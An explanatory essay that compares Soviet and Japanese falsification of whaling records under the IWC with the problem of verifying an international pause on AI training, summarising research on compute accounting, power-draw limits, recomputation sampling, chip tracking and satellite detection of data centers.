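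Later, two telegrams arrived at the same time. In one, the first vice-minister, Vladimir Kamentsev, called hunting illegal whales unacceptable. In the other, two officials suggested that the fleet add 12,000 tons to its target. The inspectors took Kamentsev's telegram seriously and gave captains and harpooners their strictest warnings. The captains now tried to avoid nursing mothers, which made up as many as 40% of the sperm whales in the groups they met, and for three days the fleet caught nothing.

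At first the inspectors punished violators, but illegally caught whales still made up 44.5% of output, and the fleet reached only 57.9% of its monthly target. The ministry then sent new instructions, and the inspectors and managers agreed to work together to meet the plan. Ivashchenko and Clapham do not know why some officials occasionally worried about the rules, but they found that production always took priority in the end.

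That year, the inspector on the *Vladivostok* fleet cabled Moscow that the fleet was killing bowhead whales, another protected species, and asked the captain to leave the area. The captain kept hunting for another two weeks before the ministry ordered him to stop. Over the season, the inspector recorded 869 illegally caught whales and 91 fines. The fines totalled 1,540 roubles across 21 people, or about 73 roubles per person. Average pay in one whaling fleet was 3,600 roubles a year before bonuses, so a 25% bonus for one month was worth about 75 roubles. Captains and harpooners, who paid the fines, earned considerably more than the average, so their fines were small compared with their bonuses.

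The ministry also rarely punished the violations that mattered most to the IWC. In the 1967 season, the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet caught roughly 3,500 whales illegally, 68.3% of its total catch. Inspectors issued fines or warnings for 618 whales, nearly all of them sperm whales. They penalized whalers for only one of the 132 right whales killed and none of the 43 blue whales. Ivashchenko and colleagues conclude from this and other reports that whalers were occasionally punished for killing calves, nursing mothers or undersized whales, but that killing a protected species was not enough to bring a penalty.

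### How the false data misled the IWC

A falsified report can do a lot of damage even when its total is nearly right. In 1970 and 1971, Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed 9,011 female and 5,725 male sperm whales but reported 1,789 females and 12,290 males. The reported total was less than 5% too low, but females made up 61% of the real catch and only 13% of the reported one, because the people editing the reports had replaced groups of small females and young whales with single adult males.

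These figures led the IWC to lower the minimum length for sperm whales to 30 feet in June 1972. This mistake encouraged the hunting of females, the sex that was already depleted. Sources give the earlier limit as either 38 feet (11.6 meters) or 35 feet, possibly because the original rules set 38 feet for factory ships and 35 for land stations.

Soviet scientists could have corrected the mistake. In 1967, five years before the IWC changed the rule, a secret report by scientists on two fleets warned that females made up as much as 95% of some hunted groups. It also warned that the population's size depended on females, and that Soviet fleets were killing more than 10,000 whales a year from such groups. Japanese whalers in the same ocean were also misreporting the sex of their sperm whales, so comparing the two countries' figures might only have made the IWC more confident in its error.

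Officials also withheld research. In the 1970s, scientists at Berzin's institute found that the North Pacific had three populations of sperm whales, while the IWC recognized two. Berzin recalls reading a letter in which Japan's agriculture minister asked the Soviet fisheries minister not to support this finding, and offered part of Japan's Antarctic sperm whale quota in return. Recognizing a third population would have cut the western North Pacific's share of the quota from a half to a third, and Japan's coastal stations hunted there. The IWC continued to recognize two populations. This account rests on Berzin's memory, and he did not know what position the Soviet delegation took, but he says none of the scientists who held the data were invited to the IWC's Scientific Committee.

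### Secrecy and the belief that everyone cheated

More than a thousand people worked in each of the largest fleets, and many of them saw illegally caught whales on deck. Because of secrecy, they could not publish what they saw or compare it with the official figures. Even doctoral dissertations based on whaling data were secret. On the voyage home, crews were told what to say if anyone asked how many whales they had caught. Before international meetings, delegates had to sign a statement of the Soviet position, and Berzin says those who departed from it could lose their jobs.

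Berzin condemned the illegal whaling in secret reports, but he also advised the regional censorship office and did his best to keep confidential data from leaking, because he thought this was in the state's interest.

Managers sometimes hid information from the fleets' own scientists too. On the northern fleets, scientists usually could not go on deck while crews processed right whales. In 1970 one fleet began falsifying whale lengths and hiding the original data from its scientists, who then had to measure the whales themselves. Berzin's institute supplied the scientists for these fleets, but decades later he believed that no records existed of the right whales killed in the Okhotsk Sea. He passed on an estimate from people involved that the fleets had killed at least a thousand there. Researchers using declassified reports later counted 132 right whales and at least 145 bowheads.

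Officials gave two standard answers to scientists or whalers who asked about the illegal catches. The first was that the Soviet Union had started late and killed less than 15% of all the whales taken in modern Antarctic whaling. Ivashchenko and Clapham call this misleading because the Soviet fleets killed many of their whales within a few years, often from populations that other countries had already reduced. The second answer was that every whaling country cheated, so any whale the Soviet fleets spared would only make money for capitalists.

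The second answer was partly true. Japanese coastal stations falsified their figures, and Aleksey Yablokov, who disclosed the Soviet fraud, later said that Soviet officials had known of cheating by Japanese fleets. Nobody has found another country that cheated on the Soviet scale. Ordinary whalers had no access to foreign sources, so they could not check what they were told.

### Could the same conditions arise under an AI pause?

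Some of the conditions behind the Soviet fraud already exist in AI, while others are conjecture.

President Trump's reluctance to add guardrails is one documented example of a government's wish to keep its lead. No order to obey a training limit exists yet, so a conflict between that wish and such an order is conjecture. It is plausible, though, because a government that joined a pause would probably still want its defense ministry or its leading AI company to be ready in case a rival broke the agreement.

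Some ways of staying ready would be lawful, such as keeping a team together or studying existing models. The danger would come from targets that only forbidden training could meet, especially if budgets or careers depended on them. A company that still paid bonuses for each model that beat the last would put its staff in much the same position as the *Dalniy Vostok* crew. Inspectors could ask to see such targets, and negotiators could require members to change them when the pause begins. But harmless targets would not prove that a country was complying. The whaling fraud needed thousands of people to keep hunting every day, so their pay had to reward hunting. A secret training project might need only a small team, which could be motivated by patriotism or a direct order.

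Secrecy in AI is also documented, but it is not in itself a sign of cheating. AI companies keep training methods and unreleased models confidential to protect them from competitors and thieves. Militaries and intelligence agencies may also keep foreign inspectors out, as the MIRI draft anticipates. It is conjecture that a government would use this secrecy to hide illegal training from most of the people working on it.

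Falsifying reports would be easier for AI training than it was for whaling. Anyone on the deck of a factory ship could recognize a humpback, but a technician can keep a data center running without knowing what its chips are computing, so most of the staff might never learn that they were helping to break the agreement. The researchers who ran the training would know, however, and would need accurate records for their own work. A secret project would probably produce a true record, as the whaling fleets did, even if very few people could see it.

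The evidence that people in AI believe everyone else would cheat is weaker. The MIRI draft assumes that governments distrust each other, and one reader of Plan A thought covert projects were feasible, but neither shows that officials believe their rivals would cheat, or that officials would use this belief to justify their own cheating. The worry is still reasonable, because a false rumor about a rival's secret project could be very hard to disprove.

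If inspections found that other countries were complying, governments could reduce this risk by sharing the results with their own AI researchers as well as diplomats. Unlike Soviet whalers, a researcher who received an illegal order would then have some evidence against the claim that everyone else was already cheating.

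## Testing reported figures for signs of falsification

Falsified figures have to look natural, and whalers in the 1960s were often bad at inventing them. Scientists could sometimes tell from a table of catches alone that something was wrong. The clearest case is Japan's reporting of sperm whale catches, which two researchers tested decades later against the secret Soviet records.

### Sperm whale lengths in the Southern Hemisphere

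Female sperm whales are much smaller than males and seldom reach 11.6 meters, the minimum legal length for factory fleets before 1972. In *Stretching the truth*, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016) used the true records of one Soviet fleet, the *Yuri Dolgorukiy*, to find out how many females of legal length a fleet could expect to catch. The records, which the Soviet whale biologist D. Tormosov had preserved, give the sex and length of 23,938 sperm whales killed between 1960 and 1975.

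From 1960 to 1971 this fleet killed 5,536 females, of which 153 (2.8%) were long enough to be legal. Over the same years Japan reported killing 5,799 females and gave legal lengths for 5,686 (98.1%) of them. The article's abstract gives 98.5%, but the counts match the 98.1% in its main text.

| Length of females (meters) | Japan's reports, 1960–71 | Soviet fleet's true records, 1960–71 | Japan's reports, 1972–79 | Soviet fleet's true records, 1972–75 |
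|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 11.1 | 97 | 5,090 | 1,125 | 3,321 |
| 11.1–11.5 | 16 | 293 | 388 | 661 |
| 11.6–12.0 | 5,133 | 129 | 131 | 155 |
| Over 12.0 | 553 | 24 | 21 | 16 |
| Total | 5,799 | 5,536 | 1,665 | 4,153 |

In a natural population, the number of animals changes gradually from one size to the next. The true Soviet records show this pattern, with 293 females in the half-meter below the minimum legal length and 129 in the half-meter above it. In Japan's early reports, the count jumps from 16 just below the minimum to 5,133 in the half-meter above it, which is 88.5% of all the females Japan reported.

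Whalers used the word "stretching" for adding a little to the recorded length of an undersized whale to avoid a penalty when a harpooner had misjudged its size. Occasional mistakes of this kind could explain a small bump in recorded lengths just above the limit, but not one that contained nine-tenths of the catch.

Careful hunting could explain part of the pattern, since gunners who spared small whales would have had few short ones to report, but it does not explain the number of large females. Japan reported 37 times as many females of legal length as the Soviet fleet found, although Soviet crews looked for the largest animals because their targets were set by weight. Gunners would also have had to judge length unbelievably well. Between 30° and 40° south, where immature males travel with the females, Japan reported killing 3,660 males and listed all but 27 as longer than 11.5 meters.

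Location does not explain the difference in reported sizes either. Large males range into colder water than females do, so fleets hunting in different places could honestly report different sizes. But both countries caught nearly all their females north of 50° south, with 22 Japanese and 17 Soviet exceptions.

Japan's figures changed abruptly when the International Observer Scheme put foreign observers on the fleets in 1972. The share of Japan's reported female catch that was legal-sized by the old standard fell from 98.1% in 1971 to 20.4% in 1972 and 7.5% in 1973. Clapham and Ivashchenko treat this as further evidence of earlier cheating, because observers made misreporting harder.

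That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the IWC lowered the minimum length to 9.2 meters in the same year. Whalers could lawfully kill smaller females and had no reason to report them as 11.6 meters long, so the reported share of long females would have fallen even without observers. The lower limit does less to explain the drop in absolute numbers. Japan reported 556 females above the old limit in 1971, 81 in 1972 and 18 in 1973. A fleet that had really been finding hundreds of large, valuable females would probably have kept catching them, though Japan was also killing fewer females overall.

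The lengths show that Japan's reports were false, but the true figures cannot be recovered from them. Clapham and Ivashchenko do not know whether Japan also changed the number or sex of the whales it reported, and they advise against using its sperm whale figures to estimate populations. They compared Japan with only one Soviet fleet and did not adjust for how many boats each side used. They also could not explain why Japan kept reporting a larger share of long females than the Soviet fleet after 1972 (9.1% against 4.1%). However, these limitations do not come close to explaining the earlier gap.

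### The same test in the North Pacific

Ivashchenko and Clapham had found the same pattern in the North Pacific a year earlier, and in that study they did adjust for effort. Japan reported that 1,525 of the 1,568 females it caught in 1968 and 1969 (97.3%) were legal, while secret Soviet records showed that 6.6% of the females caught by Soviet fleets were. To adjust for effort, the researchers divided each fleet's catch of legal females by its number of catcher boats times the days on which it caught sperm whales. Per boat per day, Japanese fleets had supposedly caught 7.6 times as many legal females as Soviet fleets in 1968 and 9.1 times as many in 1969.

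For a few weeks in August 1969, Japanese and Soviet fleets hunted in the same part of the eastern North Pacific. Two Japanese fleets reported catching 461 female whales there on 14 days, 454 of them legal. The Soviet *Slava* fleet, which hunted there from 1 to 20 August, killed 250 females, 8 of them legal. Its scientists wrote that the whales were scattered and skittish that year, and the fleet left because catches were falling. The Japanese fleets reported more legal females in those 14 days than the 381 that three Soviet fleets found in the whole year.

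In 1973 and 1974, with observers aboard and the lower limit in force, Japan's rate had dropped to 3.5 times the Soviet rate. Reported females of 12.5 meters or more fell from 141 in 1969 to two in 1973 and 1974 combined.

Overstating a whale's length does not increase the oil it yields, so a Japanese fleet that overstated the lengths of most of the females it caught should have reported too little oil for its catch. Ivashchenko and Clapham do not know how the fleets dealt with this. T. Kasuya, a Japanese biologist who had worked on factory ships, told them that catch numbers and sex were probably accurate but lengths were not. He also said that the biologists aboard were not permitted to measure whales.

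Scientists had questioned some of these lengths in 1983, but they had no independent figures to compare them with. The true Soviet records were still secret.

### What scientists noticed in the 1960s

The pile-up in reported lengths could be detected without secret records. In 1964 the IWC's Scientific Committee warned that catch reports often looked unnatural because "very many whales are reported at or just above the minimum lengths". It said this was especially true of sperm whales and that fleets were plainly not obeying the limits. A year later the IWC acknowledged "massive evidence" of large-scale violations, but it did not publish the evidence, name the countries it suspected, or take any action.

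Scientists use the catch per unit of effort to judge whether a whale population is shrinking, because a boat has to search longer for each whale when whales are scarce. In the early 1960s, both this rate and the average length of the whales caught were falling for every country whaling in the Antarctic other than the Soviet Union. The Soviet figures showed neither decline consistently, and Sidney Holt, who had to work with them, told Ivashchenko and Clapham that they were "all over the place".

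Scientists also had physical evidence from the numbered metal darts they fired into whales to track them. Crews returned the darts when they cut up the animals. Two darts fired into humpbacks came back from Soviet fleets with reports that the crews had found them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. The biologist Graham Chittleborough pointed this out in a 1965 paper without naming the country. The two reports could have been clerical errors, but they matched what Soviet officials were doing to the catch lists. Nobody asked for the original deck records, which might have revealed more.

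The IWC had appointed three population experts, Holt, Douglas Chapman and Kenneth Radway Allen, to assess the Antarctic stocks. IWC members called them the Committee of Three. They could explain the oddities they found in other countries' data but not those in the Soviet data, so they left out most of the Soviet catch and effort figures. Alexey Solyanik, a Soviet fleet captain, had advised Holt at an IWC meeting that the committee "should not waste too much time" on the Soviet data.

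This decision made sense for the committee's purposes. The committee's task, according to a summary of *Some developments in Antarctic whaling, 1962–64*, was to investigate the whale stocks and advise on conservation. It had no mandate to investigate governments, and false figures would have distorted its estimates. The estimates it produced without those figures led the IWC to cut the catch limit.

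But the strange figures were also evidence of possible falsification. No other body had the job of following them up, and governments feared that an accusation would drive the Soviet Union out of the whaling agreement. An AI agreement could at least give someone the job of investigating such figures. Analysts could still leave a country's figures out of their estimates if they found them too strange to use, but they would have to pass them to investigators who can demand the original records.

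### Adding up a data center's work

Verifying a training pause would also begin with reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two tasks. The first is checking that AI chips are used as declared and that those uses are permitted, and the second is checking for undeclared uses. Compute accounting belongs to the second task. Inspectors estimate how much computing a known data center did and check whether the declared jobs add up to that amount.

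In whaling, one check was to compare a fleet's reported catch with its oil production. In the 1960s, low oil yields per whale suggested that Japan and some other countries were killing undersized whales. Soviet officials could defeat this check when they reported fin and sei whales that didn't exist, because they supplied both the catch and the oil figures.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for the accounting, which cloud companies would apply to each customer and support with billing and usage records:

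compute used = peak speed per chip × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Suppose a data center has 10,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and the owner reports running them for 30 days at 40% utilization. The total is about 10^25 FLOP, and the owner declares jobs that add up to exactly that. If the chips really ran at 44%, the owner has hidden about 10^24 FLOP, enough to reach the upper limit in the MIRI draft. An error of four percentage points is easy to miss, and the owner's software measures utilization.

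Inspectors would want a measurement that the owner cannot edit, such as a power meter on the supply cable. Every operation uses energy, so hidden work should raise the reading. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much work an owner could still hide from a perfect meter.

The difficulty is that operations do not all cost the same. On the A100, the cost ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, mainly because of the number format. Even if inspectors know that the declared work used a 16-bit format, it could have cost anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the values being multiplied. An honest owner might have used the higher amount, so inspectors have to accept it. A cheating owner could use the lower amount and spend the difference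 on hidden work. In simplified form:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Overhead is the energy the chip uses for anything other than computing. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. On a busier chip, more energy use can be concealed, but less time is left for hidden work. The most hidden work is possible when declared work fills 42% of capacity. It could then equal 1.16 times everything the chip could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster, 8-bit format.

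This is an upper bound, and no real schedule may reach it. When the researchers ran a cheating schedule and an honest one that used the same energy, the cheating one hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity. That is still far too much for a power meter to verify a pause by itself. Inspectors who know more can lower the bound:

| What inspectors know or assume | Largest hidden work, as a share of capacity |
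|---|---|
| Power use and the number format of declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of declared work, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much as two measured AI workloads | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, because speed affects voltage and voltage affects energy. Kimpson and colleagues say inspectors have no deployable way to observe clock speed, and without it the bound stays near 1. They also measured only single chips, using the chips' own energy counters. A meter outside the chip would also measure the energy used for cooling and power conversion, which would add uncertainty, and nobody has worked out the bound for a whole data center.

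### Recomputing random samples

Nobody could measure a whale again after the crew had cut it up. Inspectors can repeat a computation, however, if the owner has saved what went into it. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, was an early proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs by monitoring the hardware, and later proposals often include recomputing part of the declared work. A basic version would go as follows:

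1. The owner divides all of a data center's work into segments and logs each one. For a stretch of training, the record includes the code, the data and saved copies of the model from the start and end. For a customer's question, it includes the model, the question and the answer.
2. The owner gives inspectors a hash of every record. This is a short code calculated from the data, and it would no longer match if anyone changed the record later.
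3. Inspectors choose segments at random, and the owner supplies the full records for those segments.
4. A computer that the inspectors trust repeats the work and compares the results.

Inspectors need to check relatively few segments to find a false one. If a share p of the segments is false, each random check has a probability of 1 − p of picking a true one, so the probability that k checks find at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If 1% of segments are false, 300 checks have a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of finding at least one.

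| Share of segments that are false | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed depends on the forbidden run's share of the data center's work, not on the total number of segments, and that share is smaller in a larger data center. In the example with 10,000 chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP is about 10% of a month's computing, and 29 checks would probably find it. With 100,000 chips and a full year, the same run is about 0.08%, and inspectors would need about 3,800 checks. These figures assume that every segment contains the same amount of computing. If inspectors drew from a list of jobs instead, they would almost never pick a single training job, however large, from among millions of customer requests.

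The calculation also assumes that the owner cannot predict the sample. An owner who knew which segments inspectors would check could report those accurately and falsify the rest, so the sample has to be drawn after the hashes are fixed, and neither side should control the selection. In 1966, 73% of the *Dalniy Vostok* whaling fleet's catch was illegal. An outsider who examined three random carcasses would have had a 98% chance of finding a violation, but the only inspectors aboard were Soviet.

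Sampling the log cannot detect work that is missing from it. Checking every whale listed in a Soviet catch report would not have revealed a humpback that officials had deleted. Recomputation must therefore be paired with compute accounting to show that the log covers nearly everything the chips did.

Repeating a computation may also give a slightly different result, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors then have to accept small differences, and an owner might hide something within them. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem: detecting code and data that an owner has designed to pass a partial check.

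Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device to make the log harder to falsify. One would sit on each cable between a data center and the outside world and hash all the traffic, so the owner could not rewrite the record unnoticed. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. When they challenged one, the owner would send the data behind it to a secure facility, which would check the data without showing it to the inspectors. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges would detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence.

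The device is meant to stop the results of a hidden training run from leaving the building through the monitored cables. It would not directly stop the run itself, and guards or cameras would still have to make sure the results had no other way out.

### How ready these methods are

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues described a plausible answer to every technical problem they had identified, but wrote that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested". They expected that the hardware-based methods could still be circumvented until research had advanced substantially. By late 2026, researchers had tested some of the parts, mostly on single chips. The traffic-hashing device was still a design, though its inventors thought a small team of engineers could build a demonstration within a few months.

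The most encouraging test checked what kind of work a chip was doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A program learned the normal pattern of the current and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. Over a day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer-style work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

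The method depends on a trustworthy reference recording, just as the whale study depended on true Soviet lengths. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the alarm went off almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. When the reference included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training completely. Inspectors could test the monitor by running known training, but this test exposed only some of the corrupted references. The experiment also used a small model, and the simulated cheater did not adapt to the detector.

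Other methods use classifiers that learn to recognize training from examples. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that researchers had not systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Kimpson summarizes two 2026 studies that did include disguised training. One classifier was 97% accurate on unfamiliar models and the other reached 98% across nine types of chip, but detection fell as low as 48% and 43%, respectively, against certain disguises that were not among their examples. In the first study, adding a second test raised detection to at least 98%.

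A more sceptical assessment, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, considered what it would take for checks on declared work to slow training substantially. One of its answers was proof that accounts for more than 95% of a data center's computation. A government might have about 5% of its chips in secret data centers anyway, so hiding a few percent more in known ones would gain it little. The author knew of no prototype that reached this level, but in a later edit judged that developing such measures at short notice was feasible and expected some prototypes within months.

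Even with every favorable assumption, Kimpson and colleagues could use power measurements to limit hidden work only to 5.9% of capacity, just short of the target. They calculate that a trusted on-site reading of the chip's overhead would lower this to 3.0%, but that still assumes inspectors know the clock speed and what kind of work a cheater would hide.

The slowdown caused by recomputation may be as large an obstacle as its accuracy. In a discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one reader accepted that exact recomputation works for a single model answering questions, but argued that requiring it for every program in a fleet of data centers would be much harder. Some operations have no exactly repeatable version, and any software update could stop the recomputed results from matching the originals. The reader expected this to slow honest work so much that owners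 would move it to unmonitored chips. This is only a prediction, but it is a reason to test recomputation on whole data centers before an agreement depends on it. While engineers ran those tests, a pause that began in early 2027 would have to rely mainly on inspectors inside the buildings and on keeping idle chips switched off.

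## Looking for activity that was never reported

Checks on reported figures work only for reported activity. A government with a secret data center could leave it out of its declarations, as Iraq did with some of its nuclear sites before 1991. Outsiders then have to look for signs that the government does not control. The Soviet whaling fraud left three such signs: the country had more ships than its quota required, other crews saw its fleets hunting out of season, and humpback whales disappeared from the coasts of Australia and New Zealand. Decades later, geneticists found that they could also check on whalers by testing the whale meat on sale.

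### Surplus ships and surplus chips

In 1958 the Soviet Union surprised the other whaling countries by announcing that it would add four large fleets in the Antarctic. The others offered it 20% of the catch limit if it added no more than three in seven years, and it agreed. By 1961–62 it had four Antarctic fleets instead of two, but its share was still 20%.

Most whaling countries had too many ships, so this was less damning than it looks in hindsight. The table shows each country's quota per fleet, based on the national quotas given by Ivashchenko and Clapham and an assumed total limit of 15,000 blue whale units (BWU) for 1962.

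| Country | Quota per fleet, 1962 (BWU) | Quota per fleet, 1966 (BWU) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 707 | 408 |
| Norway | 686 | 400 |
| Soviet Union | 750 | 356 |
| United Kingdom | 675 | No quota |
| Netherlands | 900 | No quota |

In 1962 the Soviet Union had a larger quota per fleet than Japan or Norway. Its fleets stood out because they were new and very large, while other whalers were talking about cutting back. In the 1966–67 season the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet alone killed 1,018 blue whale units, almost the entire 1,067 quota for all three Soviet fleets. It also killed 3,487 sperm whales, which did not count toward the quota, so hunting them was a lawful reason for the Soviet Union to own extra ships.

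Whaling also appeared to lose the Soviet Union a lot of money. The historians Tønnessen and Johnsen calculated that in the early 1960s it spent 2.4 times as much producing whale oil as buying the oil would have cost. They did not know that the catch figures they used were false. Such losses would have looked suspicious in a private company, but a state-owned industry did not need to make a profit.

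A government could explain surplus AI chips just as easily, for example as a reserve for future demand. But if inspectors knew how many chips the factories had made and where each one went, they would not have to judge how many the government needed. They could detect missing chips by comparing the number made with the number accounted for.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, because only a few companies can make the chips, while developers may learn to train one model across many small sites. Inspectors would count the chips at the factory or at a declared data center, then use cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could also confirm their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, because the response time limits how far a chip can be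 from each server. An owner who extracted a chip's secret digital key could fake its location, so this method needs better protection against tampering than current chips have.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could already track nearly all new chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at the few factories involved.

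Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to its owner also does not show where it is, and Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15% of the chips.

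### Sightings at sea and from space

Sidney Holt recalled that few sightings of Soviet fleets hunting out of season or in temperate waters appeared in the IWC's final reports, though some are in unpublished committee papers.

Such sightings depended on luck. *A Whale of a Deception* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2009) describes how the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* fleet sailed openly through the Suez Canal in October 1966, apparently on its way to the Antarctic, but turned northeast off the Arabian coast. Between 4 and 21 November it killed more than 300 whales from Oman to the Maldives, most of them protected humpbacks or blue whales. Only some local fishermen seem to have noticed.

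The fleet also kept its reports consistent with its supposed route. On a voyage two years earlier, its crew had killed a Bryde's whale in the Gulf of Aden. Bryde's whales do not live in the Antarctic, so a political officer told the senior biologist to record the catch as a sei whale.

Satellites can search for data centers much more systematically, and they do not need the other government's permission. What they can recognize depends mainly on the cooling equipment, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain:

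| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power use | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody had tried to hide these data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

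Electricity records could help find unreported data centers, because a data center uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, unlike an office. But aluminum smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and the US government has identified 137 of those mines in the United States. Inspectors could check every data center that uses more than 10 MW, since there are an estimated 335 to 1,325 worldwide, but an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW. The records would also have to come from power companies, which a cheating government could order to falsify them.

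Under the MIRI draft, any unregistered cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would break the agreement, whatever it was used for. A satellite image cannot show whether a data center is training a forbidden model, but proving a violation would not require this. Inspectors who got inside would only need to count the chips. By contrast, the crew of a factory ship in the Antarctic before the season could always claim to be there for some other purpose.

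### The humpback collapse

Soviet fleets killed 25,474 humpbacks in the 1959–60 and 1960–61 Antarctic seasons. Many of these whales migrated past Australia and New Zealand, where whalers hunted them lawfully from shore. Catches at the shore stations soon fell, according to figures collected in *Catches of Humpback Whales, Megaptera novaeangliae, by the Soviet Union* (Clapham, Mikhalev and colleagues, 2009).

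| Humpbacks killed | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Antarctic fleets (season ending that year) | 4,039 | 12,945 | 12,529 | 5,507 |
| Tangalooma, eastern Australia | 660 | 660 | 591 | 68 |
| Byron Bay, eastern Australia | 150 | 150 | 140 | 105 |
| Norfolk Island | 150 | 170 | 170 | 4 |
| New Zealand | 318 | 361 | 80 | 32 |

The stations in eastern Australia and New Zealand closed for lack of whales. An earlier warning came from western Australia, where the stations caught only 700 of their quota of 1,175 humpbacks in 1959. The *Slava* fleet had killed 6,274 whales from that population in the previous two Antarctic seasons. But other countries had also hunted it heavily since the war, so the decline could have happened without cheating.

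Graham Chittleborough, the Australian biologist who noticed the misreported whale tags, used his long studies of these populations to estimate how fast the whales were dying. The known catches were too small to explain the rate. After considering other causes, he concluded in 1965 that someone must be killing large numbers of humpbacks illegally.

When the IWC's 1963 meeting noted a sharp rise in humpback deaths, Soviet fleets had already killed about 90% of the 48,702 humpbacks they would eventually kill in the Southern Hemisphere.

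Even an obvious effect can be hard to explain without the true records. In 1991 the biologist Scott Baker looked for humpbacks in New Zealand's Cook Strait, once a regular migration route, and found none. Local people had not seen one there for 30 years. According to Science (2009), researchers explained the absence only after they matched the secret Soviet catches to the areas where each population fed.

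An AI pause would lack even this delayed warning. Australian whalers hunted the same whale populations as the Soviet fleets and kept their own catch records, which the illegal hunting affected. A secret training run uses electricity and chips, but it does not deplete anything that other countries share and count, and the chips can be used again.

### Whale meat on sale and unexplained models

Whalers have to sell what they catch, which gives investigators another chance to find illegal whales. In 1993 the biologists Scott Baker and Steve Palumbi visited Japanese markets and bought meat labeled simply "whale". They had to do much of the genetic work in their hotel rooms because of restrictions on moving whale tissue across borders, as *Evolutionary Trees from the Tabloids and Beyond* recounts. They compared part of a gene from each sample with sequences from known whales to identify the species.

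Later tests could also identify individual whales, using stretches of DNA that vary between animals. Baker, Steel and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic evidence of illegal trade in protected whales*, tested 13 products from a sushi restaurant in Seoul and found four species of large whale and a dolphin. One of the whales was the Antarctic minke, which does not live in the Northern Hemisphere. A piece of fin whale matched meat sold in Japan two years earlier at all seven DNA markers tested. The probability of a chance match was about 7 in 100 billion, so the meat almost certainly came from the same animal and had been traded illegally. The team also bought sei whale at a restaurant in Los Angeles.

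Researchers who test enough meat can also check reported catch totals. Oregon State University reported that Baker's team had found meat from 15 different fin whales on sale in Japan in 2006 and 2007, two more than Japan said it had killed for research in that period. The extra two could have come from an illegal hunt, but the DNA alone could not show how they died.

Researchers can also estimate how many whales they missed. Suppose one market survey finds 20 different whales, a second finds 20, and 5 of them appear in both. The second survey found a quarter of the whales from the first, so if it also found a quarter of all the whales on sale, the total is about 80:

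estimated total = whales in first survey × whales in second survey ÷ whales in both

Real markets are more complicated because meat from each whale gradually sells out. Baker, Cooke and Lavery (2007) treated this like radioactive decay, with less of each animal remaining every week, according to Oregon State University. They estimated in *Estimating the number of whales entering trade using DNA profiling* that sellers in South Korea had handled about 827 minke whales from 1999 to 2003, while official reports listed 458.

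Inspectors could try the same calculation with data centers, by searching once through sales records and once through satellite images. If the two searches found mostly the same undeclared sites, there would probably be few left to find. But the method assumes that each search is about equally likely to find any given site. A government that hid a site from one search would probably hide it from the other too, so the estimate of undeclared sites would be too low.

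The closest equivalent to illegal whale meat would be a model on sale that no declared training run could have produced. Inspectors could ask its developer for the training records. But a government could keep a secret model off the market and use it internally for weapons research or cyberattacks. A surprisingly capable model also would not prove that someone had broken a compute limit, since better algorithms can produce the same ability with less compute.

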